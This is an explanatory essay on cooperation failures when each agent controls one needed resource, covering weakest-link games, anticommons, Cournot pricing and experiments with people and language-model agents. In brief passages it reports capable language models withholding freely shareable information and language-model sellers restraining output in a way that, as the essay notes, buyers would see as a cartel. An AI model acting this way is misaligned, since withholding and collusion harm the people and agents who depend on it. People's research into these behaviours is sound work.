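# Cooperation failures when each agent controls one resource

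## The game and its terms

A cooperation failure is an outcome that leaves every member of a group worse off than another outcome they could have reached together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes many such failures. Most of the famous ones involve something the members share, such as a pasture, a fishery or a common fund. In a less familiar kind, each member alone controls one resource that all of them need. A shortage of any one resource then harms everyone, including members who have plenty of the resource they control.

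Water and energy supply come close to this pattern. Desalinating and pumping water takes a lot of energy, and extracting fuel and cooling power plants takes a lot of water, but governments largely make policy for the two separately (Grogan 2020, *Co-design and Co-simulation for Engineering Systems*). The members of such a group can be people, firms, states or computer programs. Game theorists call all of them agents, which means only that each one chooses between actions and does better under some results than others.

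### Three holders and one bundle

Suppose one agent controls all the food, another all the water and a third all the power. Each is a *holder*, an agent that alone controls the supply of one resource type. One unit of a resource is what the whole group needs for a day. A day's food is no use without water and power, so the group needs *bundles* containing one unit of each. Economists call such resources *perfect complements* because they are useful only in fixed proportions, so the scarcest one sets the output. If the holders supply 10 units of food, 10 of power and 4 of water, the group gets 4 bundles, and 6 units of food and 6 of power go to waste.

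Each holder i picks a supply level sᵢ between 0 and 10 without seeing what the others pick. Every bundle is worth an amount a to each of the three, and every unit supplied costs its holder c, so holder i earns

a · min(s₁, s₂, s₃) − c · sᵢ

With a = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs come out as follows.

| Supplies (food, water, power) | Bundles | Food holder earns | Water holder earns | Power holder earns |
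|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 4, 10 | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 0, 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For simplicity, the formula gives all three holders the full benefit of each bundle, and nobody's use leaves less for the others. This suits power for a settlement where they all live, but it suits food less well, since two people can't eat the same loaf. If the holders had to divide the bundles, they would have to trade or bargain over the shares as well as decide how much to supply.

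### How the group gets stuck

A *best response* is the choice that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. Suppose the lower of the other two supplies is m. As long as a holder supplies less than m, one more unit completes another bundle, which brings it 2 and costs it 1. Beyond m, one more unit completes nothing and still costs 1. The best response is therefore to supply exactly m. The same is true of *weakest-link games*, in which the lowest contribution sets the benefit for all. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes the best response in these games as matching the minimum of the others.

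A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every agent's choice is a best response to the others'. Any common level is one here. If all three supply k, each earns 2k − k = k and none can do better by moving alone. In whole units that gives eleven equilibria, from 0 to 10, and all three holders prefer each one to the one below it. Unequal supplies never form an equilibrium, because whoever supplies more than the minimum could save by coming down. The reasoning needs only that a is greater than c and that c is greater than zero. (If c were greater than a, supplying nothing would be the only equilibrium, and no loss to anyone, since the bundles would cost the group more than they brought in.)

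A group can stay at zero even though ten bundles' worth of benefit is available. This is a *coordination failure*, in which a group is stuck in a poor equilibrium although all its members would prefer another that exists. A food holder that moves from zero to 10 alone loses 10. If the water holder moves with it, both lose 10, because there is still no power. All three holders must move together to raise the group from zero, but any one of them can bring it down from 10.

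In the running example, a holder at 10, 10, 10 has no temptation to withhold, because cutting its supply to 9 saves 1 and loses 2. A *social dilemma* is a game in which each agent gains by a choice that leaves the group worse off. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives it these payoffs: two players who cooperate get 1 each, two who defect get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while the other player loses 0.5. A player in this game gains by defecting whatever the other player does, but a holder in the running example gains by withholding only if someone else is going to withhold. The whole difficulty in the example therefore lies in what each holder expects of the others.

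The Stag Hunt, in the same paper, is a closer match. Two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag and 0 each if both settle for a hare, while one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. The running example has the same payoff structure when reduced to two holders and two supply levels, 0 and 10. The corresponding payoffs are 10, 0 and −10, respectively.

This depends on the payoffs as well as on who controls each resource. If supplying a unit of water took more from its holder than the 2 that a bundle brings, the holder would gain by withholding it even if the other two agents supplied their resources in full.

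### Common pools, public goods and anticommons

The food, water and power game is easy to mistake for one of three better-known games that also end in shortage or waste. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) ran several of these games with language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions and writes the messages. The payoffs in their versions make the differences easy to see.

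A *common pool* is a stock that several agents draw from and can deplete by overuse. In Kumar and colleagues' version, ten agents share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 10. The experimenters triple whatever is left and divide it equally. An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 and gives up 0.3, its share of what that unit would have become, so each does best to take all it can. If all ten do so, each ends with 10 units instead of the 30 it would have received if nobody had taken any. No agent has sole control of a resource in this game, and the harm comes from taking too much.

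An ordinary *public good* is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed, and its size depends on the sum of the contributions. One of the funds in the same study returns 1.5 tokens for every token contributed, split among ten players, so the giver gets back 0.15. Each player does better by keeping its tokens and benefiting from the others' contributions, which is called free-riding. Because the contributions add up, a generous player can make up for one who gives little, but a player who holds only food can't make up for missing water.

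The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which compared public goods whose amount is the sum of the contributions with others whose amount is the smallest or the largest contribution. He noted that under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets the amount, each individual has a veto on the total, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. He concluded that communities underprovide much less under this rule than under the sum. In the running example, a holder has no reason to free-ride, because shirking cuts its own benefit along with everyone else's. But the holders still don't know which of the eleven equilibria to expect.

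The *anticommons* is the closest of the three to the running example in who controls what. It is a resource or bundle of resources that is used too little because several owners can each block its use. A product that needs licences from a dozen patent owners is a typical case. The holders of food, water and power can block in the same way. But patent owners can charge for their consent and may profit from holding out for a high price, while the holders in the example have no prices and gain nothing by refusing.

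| Game | Who controls what | What sets the result | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | All agents can draw on one stock | The sum of what they take | Overuse |
| Ordinary public good | Each agent controls its own contribution to one fund | The sum of what they give | Free-riding |
| Anticommons | Each owner controls a permission that every user needs | Any single refusal | Underuse through vetoes |
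| Food, water and power | Each holder controls one resource that all need | The lowest supply | Undersupply, and waste of whatever exceeds the lowest supply |

Models play these games differently. Kumar and colleagues tested the same 41 models in all three and rated 64% of play in the weakest-link game as near the best outcome for the group, compared with 2.4% in the public-goods game and 0.5% in the common-pool game. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not hold for stronger systems. But the gap is large enough that common-pool results can't safely be used to predict how agents holding separate resources will behave.

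### Miscoordination or conflict

Cooperative AI is AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues sort its problems by how far the agents' interests agree. These range from pure common interest, where any rise in one agent's payoff goes with a rise in the others', to pure conflict, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Problems in between have mixed motives.

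All three holders in the running example rank the eleven equilibria in the same order, but the game is not strictly one of pure common interest. If the food holder supplies 10 and the other two supply 4 each, the food holder earns −2 and the water holder earns 4. If the food and water holders swap supply levels, they also swap payoffs. The holders agree on how many bundles they want and disagree only about who should bear the loss from wasted supply.

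That small disagreement matters for the other main classification. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates *miscoordination*, where agents with the same objective fail to align their behaviour, from *conflict*, where agents with different objectives fail to cooperate. (A third category, collusion, covers cooperation that outsiders don't want.) Conflict includes any outcome in a mixed-motive setting from which someone could gain without anyone else losing. On that definition, three holders stuck at zero are in conflict, although none of them wants anything at another's expense. But the paper also allows for miscoordination between agents whose objectives are not quite identical, if they have a substantial element of common interest, so the running example fits both categories.

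The distinction between the two labels matters because they come with different forecasts. Hammond and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They warn that greater capability may make results worse where the agents' objectives conflict with the outcome people want. So it seems more useful to ask what a holder would gain by withholding than to argue over the label. A holder that withholds because it doubts the others may need only better information, but one that gains from a shortage can use the same information to gain more.

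Dafoe and colleagues similarly match remedies to games. In the Stag Hunt, talk can be enough, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag. The same holds for a holder that promises 10 units. A holder that means to supply nothing has no motive to lie, since it earns zero whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise alone does little. The players need a binding commitment, such as one to cooperate if and only if the other does, or an institution that changes the payoffs or links current choices to later rounds.

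If c is zero, supplying is free. A holder then can never lose by supplying 10, whatever it believes about the others, so neither gain nor fear can explain a refusal. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built an environment of this kind, where the resource to share was information, and found that several capable language models still withheld it.

### The nearest games that researchers have run

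A literature search found no standard benchmark of exactly this game, though one may still exist. The evidence comes from related games, which usually match it either in the payoffs or in who controls what.

The weakest-link game of Kumar and colleagues has the same payoffs as the running example. Each player earns twice the minimum effort minus its own, on a scale from 0 to 10. However, the game has ten players in two groups, and their contributions of effort are interchangeable. *When Agents Lie* (2026) has a similar game for five language-model agents, with efforts from 0 to 5 and a payoff of three times the minimum minus twice one's own effort. Trusting the others is riskier in that version, because each agent earns 5 if all make full effort, but an agent that makes full effort loses 10 if another makes none. In the running example, the possible gain and loss are equal.

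Calling the contributions food, water and power doesn't change the mathematics as long as the three are equally burdensome to provide and nobody can store or exchange them. Results from effort games should apply fairly well in that case, but they apply less well when one resource is more burdensome to provide than another, or when holders can store or exchange resources. Other work addresses some of these complications. *Individual Resource Games and Resource Redistributions* (2018) is a formal study in which each player has a collection of resources, chooses which to contribute, and has a goal that depends on what is contributed overall. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learning agents produce goods, trade them and consume the ones they prefer. Neither set-up is built around a single holder for each resource.

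The closest match in terms of who controls what is a planning game for people. Grogan put 15 groups of three graduate students in charge of a fictional desert nation, with one student running agriculture, one water and one energy. Farms needed water for irrigation, desalination plants needed electricity, and power stations needed oil. Each student had private goals, such as revenue for their own sector, and goals shared by all three. In the first half of the hour-long sessions, the farm players typically expanded food production, irrigation drained the aquifers, and the score on the shared goals fell. Only the water player could see the state of the aquifers, but that player could do little about it alone because new desalination plants met only a fraction of the demand.

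Groups that exchanged data more often tended to score higher on the common goals (a rank correlation of 0.53), though Grogan cautions that the study cannot show which caused which. The study's game also differs from the running example in two ways that make shortages less severe. The nation could import food, water or oil at a price, so a shortfall in one sector did not make the others' output worthless. The software also met demand automatically wherever it could, so the students decided what to build but could not withhold a resource.

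## When an agent gains by supplying less

No holder in the running example has a reason to free-ride, but this depends on Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. Suppose that a is still 2 and c is still 1, but the three supplies add up, so that any three units, even three units of food, give the same benefit as one bundle. One more unit of water then brings each holder 2/3. The water holder gives up 1 to supply it, so it does best to supply nothing, although the unit is worth 2 to the group. In the original game, the same unit brings its holder 2, as long as the others match it.

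Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. If a town's survival depends on each person doing one particular job, a person who shirks is harmed along with the neighbours. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) later reported experiments in which the players moved in turn. As the theory predicts, they found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most when only the largest contribution counted. Because later players could see what earlier ones gave, the experiments tested the temptation to withhold more than the fear of supplying alone.

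The argument holds only if the resources are useless without one another, every holder gains more from a bundle than it spends on its own part, and the holders use the bundles themselves. The last condition matters because a holder that sells to outsiders also cares about the price. If any of the three fails, an agent can gain by supplying less.

### Unequal costs

Suppose a unit of water now costs its holder 3, while a unit of food or power still costs 1 and each bundle still brings every holder 2. A bundle is then worth 6 to the group and costs 5, so the group should make as many as it can. But the water holder loses 1 on each bundle, so it does best to supply nothing, whatever the others do. The food and power holders have no use for their resources without water, so they supply nothing either. The original game had eleven equilibria, but this one has only one, in which nobody supplies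 anything. Reassuring the water holder that the others will supply food and power would not change this.

A *side payment*, a transfer from agents that gain by an agreement to one that would lose by it, would help. The food and power holders each gain 1 per bundle, so together they can offer up to 2. The water holder needs at least 1. If they settle on 1.5 and the food and power holders pay equal shares, the water holder gains 0.5 per bundle and the other two gain 0.25 each. Agreeing on the amount is a bargaining problem. The outcome at zero counts as a cooperation failure in the strict sense only when the holders can pay each other, because without payments ten bundles would leave the water holder 10 worse off.

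The water holder's interest differs from the group's only when water costs between 2 and 4 a unit. If it costs less than 2, the holder is willing to supply it, and if it costs more than 4, the bundle isn't worth making.

A shortage can also be partial. In a short 1985 correction to his paper, Hirshleifer analysed two parties who want different amounts of the shared good. Each matches the other up to the level the less willing party prefers, and that party stops there, however much the other produces. That level is therefore the best equilibrium. Within a range above it, one party can gain only at the other's expense.

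Wells are a natural example, since the first units of water are easy to reach and later ones come from deeper down. Suppose s units of water cost s²/4 in total, while food and power still cost 1 a unit. Each holder receives 2 per bundle. The fourth unit of water costs 1.75 and the fifth costs 2.25, so the water holder stops at 4. The group would do best at 8, but moving from 4 bundles to 8 would raise the food and power holders' earnings from 4 to 8 each and cut the water holder's from 4 to zero. The group therefore makes half as many bundles as it should, even though no one is behaving badly or misreading the others.

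Paying the water holder to keep pumping requires some idea of what pumping costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analysed a weakest-link game in which each participant knows only its own cost. They found several equilibria and showed that even the best is inefficient. Side payments add another problem when costs are private, because a water holder that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

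### Imperfect complements

Food, water and power aren't perfect complements in practice. A settlement short of fresh water can use more power for desalination, and one short of power can store food that keeps without refrigeration. Output depends mostly on the scarcest resource, but having plenty of another makes up part of the shortfall.

A formula with this property for two holders is

output = 2 · s₁ · s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

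If both holders supply 10 units, the output is 10, as under the minimum rule. If one supplies 10 and the other 5, the output is about 6.7, compared with 5 under the minimum rule. Suppose each unit of output still earns each holder 2, and each unit supplied costs its holder 1.44. When both supply 10, each earns 20 − 14.4 = 5.6.

To find the best response, compare what one more unit brings holder 1 with what it costs. It brings 4 · s₂² / (s₁ + s₂)², and setting that equal to 1.44 gives s₂ / (s₁ + s₂) = 0.6. Holder 1 therefore does best to supply two thirds of whatever holder 2 supplies, and the same goes for holder 2. If they begin at full supply and take turns adjusting, this happens:

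| Move | Food supplied | Water supplied | Output | Food holder earns | Water holder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Food holder cuts | 6.7 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Water holder cuts | 6.7 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Food holder cuts | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

Each cut raises the earnings of the holder that makes it, but after three cuts both holders earn well below the 5.6 they started with. The process continues towards zero, which is the only equilibrium.

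The food holder gains from the first cut because the water holder's full supply partly makes up for it. Food falls by a third, but output falls by only a fifth, so the food holder saves 4.8 in costs and gives up 4 in benefits. Under the minimum rule, with the same cost of 1.44 per unit, cutting food from 10 to 6.7 would lower its holder's payoff from 5.6 to 3.7, so neither holder would make the first cut. Being able to substitute one resource for another reduces the harm from any given shortage, which helps if a pump breaks down, but it also shifts part of the loss from a deliberate cut onto the other holder.

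Supply doesn't always unravel when the resources are imperfect complements. When the two supplies are equal, one more unit from one holder adds half a unit of output, which is worth 1 to that holder. If supplying a unit costs less than 1, each holder wants to supply more than the other, up to its capacity. If it costs exactly 1, each holder's best response is to match the other's supply, as in the original example. Supply unravels only when the cost is between 1 and 2, which is high enough that a holder gains by cutting supply and low enough that full supply is still worthwhile.

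Economists call these goods "weaker-link" goods, to distinguish them from the weakest-link extreme. Cornes and Hartley (2007) found that they lead to a single equilibrium in pure strategies, where no agent randomises. The holders in the unravelling example therefore have no better equilibrium that talking could help them reach, so improving the outcome requires changing the payoffs.

### Separate prices

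Holders that sell their resources can create a shortage by charging too much, without destroying or wasting anything. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the theory in 1838 in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. Economists now call his case complementary monopoly.

Suppose the holders of food, water and power sell to settlers who need all three. The keenest settler would pay 1 for a bundle, and the others would pay less, spread evenly down to zero. If the prices of the three resources add up to P, a fraction 1 − P of the settlers buy. The holders have full stores and no production costs. With n holders instead of three, holder i charges pᵢ and earns

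pᵢ · (1 − p₁ − p₂ − … − pₙ)

When a holder raises pᵢ slightly, it earns a little more from every settler who still buys, but it loses the few who now find the bundle too expensive. The gain is proportional to the number of buyers, 1 − P. The loss is proportional to pᵢ, the price each lost buyer would have paid the holder. The holder stops raising its price when the two are equal, at pᵢ = 1 − P. Every holder faces the same P, so all charge the same price p, and P = np. Solving p = 1 − np gives p = 1/(n + 1).

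| Number of owners | Each charges | Total price | Share of settlers who buy | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Three separate owners charge 0.75 in total and earn 0.1875 between them. A single owner of all three resources would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25. Buyers and sellers are both better off with one monopolist than with three, even though a monopoly is usually bad for buyers.

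The three owners could copy the single owner by charging 1/6 each, and each would then earn 0.083 instead of 0.0625. But if two of them keep to 1/6, the third earns the most by doubling its price to 1/3. It then earns 0.111, while the other two fall to 0.056 each. Separate pricing is therefore a social dilemma. When one owner raises its price, some buyers stop buying all three resources, but that owner bears only its own share of the lost sales.

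Competition lawyers know this as the Cournot effect. *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, a commentary on his book, quotes merger guidelines that use the name. According to the guidelines, separate sellers of complementary goods ignore the extra sales their price cuts bring each other, but a merged firm may take those sales into account. So a merger may lower prices if the firms' products are useful only together, even if the same merger between rivals would worry a regulator.

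### Empty shops and coloured tickets

The legal scholar Michael Heller brought the problem to wide attention in 1998 with an article on Moscow, *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*. Many shops there stood empty after the end of communism, while traders did business from kiosks on the pavement outside. A would-be shopkeeper needed the consent of several parties, any one of which could keep the shop shut. *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together* (Depoorter and Vanneste, 2006), which retells the case, lists local, regional and federal agencies and the mafia among these parties.

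*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) supplied the formal model of the anticommons that Heller had said was missing. In the model, a vacant lot next to a village is used for parking, which is convenient but becomes less valuable as the lot fills up. One person sells green tickets and another sells red ones, and a driver needs one of each to get in. As in Cournot's result for two owners, each seller charges 1/3 in the units used above, a third of the possible cars come in, and the sellers earn 2/9 between them.

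Their new step was to treat the same lot as a commons. Suppose two people can each let cars in, but neither can keep the other's cars out. Each lets in enough cars to fill a third of the lot. With the lot two thirds full, crowding lowers the value of a space to 1/3. Together they again earn 2/9, so too many vetoes waste exactly as much as too many users. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that this exact match depends on the value of a space falling linearly as the lot fills. In both versions, waste grows with the number of participants, and the lot's value approaches zero as that number becomes very large.

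That runs against the usual case for competition. When rival firms undercut one another, their customers gain what the firms lose. In the parking lot nobody gains the lost revenue, because it comes from spaces left empty or spoiled by crowding. The two sellers could reach the best outcome by colluding, but Buchanan and Yoon assume they don't trust each other enough to do so.

The model may not fully apply to officials who issue permits. A wildlife agency or a planning office may not be trying to earn anything, and the law may let it refuse only for cause. A holder with a strong non-financial objection may turn down any compensation, so a side payment that would satisfy Cournot's owners could fail.

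### What people ask for in experiments

Experiments on the anticommons are scarce compared with those on shared pools. *From “Tragedy” to “Disaster”* (Vanneste, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments that compared the problems directly.

In the first, 30 psychology students played a version of Monopoly in groups of three. Each group jointly owned two amusement parks. One park was a commons. Every seventh turn, each player could withdraw any sum from it, and the experimenters removed attractions of equal value. The other was an anticommons, where a player could buy half the park for themselves only by bidding more than the sum of the other two players' asking prices. Players withdrew an average of 4,523 in game currency from the commons and asked an average of 26,797 for their consent in the anticommons. Only one of the ten groups sold both halves of the anticommons park before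 the game ended.

The gap is large but hard to interpret. A player who gave up half the park also had to pay the new owner on every later visit, so part of the asking price compensated for a real loss. The rest may have been an attempt to get more money out of the buyer, and the averages don't separate the two.

The second experiment was a questionnaire for 258 students about an oil well or a forest with five owners. In the anticommons version of the forest story, one owner wanted to cut part of the forest, and each of the others named a price for agreeing. A sale was certain if they all asked for 10,000 euros or less, and the chance fell by ten percentage points for every extra 5,000. In the commons version, each owner chose how much to take, and the chance that the forest would recover fell on the same schedule as that amount rose. The anticommons owners asked for about 27,400 euros in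 the oil story and 29,200 in the forest story, while the commons owners took about 17,700 and 17,600.

Vanneste and colleagues concluded that the anticommons brings out more selfish behaviour, but the schedule suggests another reading. An owner who applies it to its own price gets the largest expected payment, 18,000, by asking 30,000. The average asking prices were close to that, so the students in the anticommons version priced much as Cournot's owners would. In the commons version, the money an owner took was certain and only the forest's recovery was at risk, so a self-interested owner would have taken more than the students did. On this reading, holding a veto didn't make the students greedier; they held back when taking from a shared pool but not when setting a price.

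Vanneste and colleagues' explanation fits this fairly well. They suggested that people think of a veto as something they own and don't feel they are doing harm when they set a high price for it, whereas someone who overuses a pool can see that others will go short. In *Why did they claim too much?*, van Hiel, Vanneste and de Cremer (2008) asked people to judge cooperative and uncooperative behaviour in both dilemmas. The judges thought the cooperative person more prosocial in each, but the difference was smaller in the anticommons. If people don't much blame a holder for overcharging, the threat of disapproval will do less to restrain the holder.

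A developer who needs several adjoining plots of land faces the same problem as a driver who needs two tickets. Depoorter and Vanneste used a hypothetical survey of students to study this kind of assembly. Each student was one of five owners of a part worth 50 dollars, and a buyer needed some or all of the parts. The average asking price rose with the number needed:

| Parts the buyer needs (of five) | Average asking price per part | Total for the parts needed | Market value of those parts |
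|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $65 | $129 | $100 |
| 3 | $70 | $209 | $150 |
| 4 | $76 | $305 | $200 |
| 5 | $100 | $501 | $250 |

An owner who asked too much risked losing the sale to a neighbour when the buyer needed only two parts. But when the buyer needed all five, any owner could block the purchase, and the price per part was twice its market value. Only 20 students answered each version, so the individual averages are rough, but a second test that gave the same students all four versions produced a similar pattern.

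In another version, the students knew how much the complete set was worth to the buyer. Each asked for about a quarter of that sum, whether it was 300 dollars or 10,000. Since there were five owners, asking for more than a fifth each pushed the total above what the set was worth. With 10,000 dollars at stake, the five prices came to 12,300.

Uncertainty made the gap wider. When the buyer had only a 10% chance of making the profit, each owner still asked for about 14% of the full amount, so the five prices together came to seven times what the project was worth on average. With a 1% chance, they came to 57 times its average worth. The owners seem to have focused on the best case and largely ignored how unlikely it was. This suggests that risky projects that need many owners' consent may suffer most.

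These were opening prices for imaginary property, and no student lost money when a sale fell through. Depoorter and Vanneste argue that opening prices tend to persist in later negotiation, but real owners might well lower theirs to save a profitable deal. The survey is better evidence of how far apart the parties start than of how often they fail to agree.

In *A “More-is-Better” heuristic in anticommons dilemmas*, De Kwaadsteniet, Gross and van Dijk (2023) paid participants according to the results. Two sellers held the pieces of a four-piece puzzle, which was worth nothing unless complete. A buyer with 20 points could earn 20 more by completing it. In each of 20 rounds, the sellers named prices while the buyer named the most they would pay each seller. The first of the three experiments had 41 groups of three. In some groups each seller held two pieces, and in others the split was unequal.

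Sellers with more pieces asked for more, and buyers offered them more, even though the number of pieces should make no difference, since one missing piece spoils the puzzle as much as three do. This did not necessarily prevent agreement, but it left the two sellers with unequal earnings. In the running example, the holder of a large granary might expect more than the holder of a small but indispensable well, and the well's holder might accept less.

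In all of these experiments, a seller that blocks a sale usually loses only a payment, so the results provide little evidence on whether holders who need the bundle themselves would hold out as long.

### The dispute over patents

Patents are the best-known suspected anticommons outside laboratory experiments. In 1998 Heller and the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg argued in *Science* that too many patents on early biomedical research could stop useful products from reaching patients. A company developing a diagnostic test might need licences for several stretches of one chromosome, each from a different owner. De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues note that hundreds of companies had obtained tens of thousands of DNA-related patents since the 1970s. Lawyers call a dense overlap of patents a patent thicket.

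Critics reply that surveys of scientists have not found patents holding back research in this way. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, his essay for Wealth of the Commons, Heller answers that underuse is hard to see because companies don't advertise the cures they abandon. Surveys can't easily count projects that nobody began, but the same argument could excuse any lack of evidence, so it can't establish that the losses are large.

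Both sides may also be partly right. Cournot's result holds when the owners set their prices separately and make no deal, but patent owners who expect a valuable product have a strong reason to seek a deal, such as licensing their patents jointly. Thickets could then create the pressure that the theory describes without stopping much research, while still causing legal fees and delays that would not show up in a count of abandoned projects.

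Oil fields provide stronger evidence, because the gain from agreement is easier to estimate. Several owners often hold land above one reservoir, and they can recover more oil if they run it as a single unit. Depoorter and Vanneste cite work by the economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins, who found that such agreements can fail even when the gains are very large. But an oil field is also a common pool, because each owner can drain oil from under its neighbours, so these failures are not a pure example of too many vetoes.

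### Rivals are not complements

Economists use the term "Cournot game" for Cournot's better-known model, in which rivals sell the same good. *Introduction to Ch. VII & IX of Researches into the Mathematical Principles* observes that Cournot had rivals choose quantities and complementary monopolists choose prices, without explaining the difference. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested language-model agents on the Cournot game and found more cooperation than Nash equilibrium predicts.

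Their agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro. In one two-player version, an agent that chose the quantity x earned x · (15 − total quantity). At the Nash equilibrium, both choose 5 and earn 25 each, but if both choose 3.75, each earns about 28. The agents started at 5. In the second round one of them cut its quantity to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the experimenters raised one agent's quantity to 5.6, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. Cooperation weakened towards the end of the game, and in the last round the agent played its best response.

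In the other game, agents shared the capacity of a network. Each agent bid, received a share in proportion to its bid, and paid the amount it bid. Two equal agents that both bid 0.5 each get half the capacity and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. The agents moved towards these lower bids and ended close to the best joint result.

The agents' behaviour depended a great deal on how their instructions were worded. Agents told to maximise the current round's earnings settled at the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise total earnings, with no further advice, changed their choices only slowly. The prompt printed in the paper for the cooperative runs includes an explanation that everyone gains if all lower their bids together, and advice to match a low bid and punish exploitation. These runs are good evidence that the agents can carry out a cooperative plan, but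 because the prompt supplied the plan, they are much weaker evidence that the agents would think of one themselves.

Cooperation also broke down in two situations that matter when agents hold separate resources. Groups of more than two agents failed to cooperate when they could see only the total of everyone's choices, even though an agent needs only that total to work out its own earnings. Agents that valued the good very differently switched abruptly to their selfish best responses.

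Even where it succeeded, cooperation between rivals differs from cooperation between holders of complements. The following comparison uses the same units as for the settlers, with three sellers in each case.

| Sellers | Total price, acting separately | Quantity sold, acting separately | Total price, acting together | Quantity sold, acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals with the same good | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
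| Owners of complements | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Joint revenue rises from 0.1875 to 0.25 in both rows. Owners of complements achieve this by selling more, which also benefits their customers, while rivals achieve it by selling less, which harms theirs. That harm is why the law usually forbids rivals to agree to sell less. A buyer would see the restraint that Yao and colleagues count as cooperation as a cartel.

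The two kinds of seller are also affected in opposite ways by one another's troubles. If one of three rival water companies has a broken pump, the other two can sell more water at a higher price. But the food and power companies lose their customers if the only water company's pump breaks.

For the sellers, though, the mathematics is the same. If x is a price instead of a quantity, x · (15 − total) is what the owner of a complement earns when demand is 15 minus the total price. Two such owners would each charge 5 at the Nash equilibrium, and both would earn more if they each charged 3.75. An agent that reasoned only from the payoffs would play both games the same way. However, the students in the study by Vanneste and colleagues treated a pool and a veto quite differently, and the Gemini agents did worse when they saw a total instead of the separate choices. Language-model agents that limit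 their output when they are rivals may therefore not lower their prices when they own complements.

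## When supplying pays only if everyone else supplies

A group can run short even when no holder gains by the shortage. In the original game of food, water and power, a holder does best to match the lower of the other two supplies, so if all three expect the same level, anywhere from 0 to 10, none gains by supplying a different amount. They can't work out from the payoffs which level to expect. A food holder that thinks the water holder will supply nothing should supply nothing as well. So should a food holder that thinks the water holder is willing to supply but will hold back because it doubts the power holder will supply.

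Economists use the term *strategic uncertainty* for doubt about what the other agents will choose. It can remain even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs perfectly.

### How much confidence a holder needs

Suppose each of the other holders supplies either 10 or nothing. It supplies 10 with probability p, and the holders decide independently. If there are n holders, the other n − 1 all supply 10 with probability pⁿ⁻¹. A holder that supplies 10 itself pays 10c whatever happens and receives 10a only if all the others supply too. On average it earns

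10a · pⁿ⁻¹ − 10c

It earns zero by supplying nothing, so supplying 10 is the better choice only if

pⁿ⁻¹ > c/a

In the running example, c/a is one half. The table gives the lowest p that makes supplying worthwhile, first with the usual benefit of 2 per bundle and then with a benefit of 4.

| Number of holders | Confidence needed in each other holder (a = 2) | Confidence needed (a = 4) |
|---|---|---|
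| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With three holders, a food holder that believes each of the others is 80% likely to supply should supply too, because both others will supply 64% of the time. With ten holders and the same 80% likelihood for each, all nine others will supply only 13% of the time, and supplying 10 loses 7.3 on average. A bigger benefit helps the larger group less than the smaller one.

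A compromise such as supplying 5 doesn't help. Each of the ten units has the same chance of completing a bundle, so if the first is worth supplying, all ten are.

A larger group makes cooperation this much harder only if the holders decide independently. If one event determines all their decisions, such as a rumour that they all believe or all ignore, then the others all supply with probability p, and supplying pays if p exceeds 0.5, whatever the size of the group. The same is true if the holders are copies of one program and respond alike to the same situation. A new member makes the group more fragile to the extent that it might fail to supply for a reason that doesn't affect the others.

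### The experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil

Theorists have proposed two criteria for choosing among the levels, and in a large group they give different answers. *Payoff dominance* selects the equilibrium that pays everyone the most, which is 10. *Risk dominance* selects the one that is safer for an agent unsure what the others will do, which is 0. The best-known test of which level people actually choose is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990).

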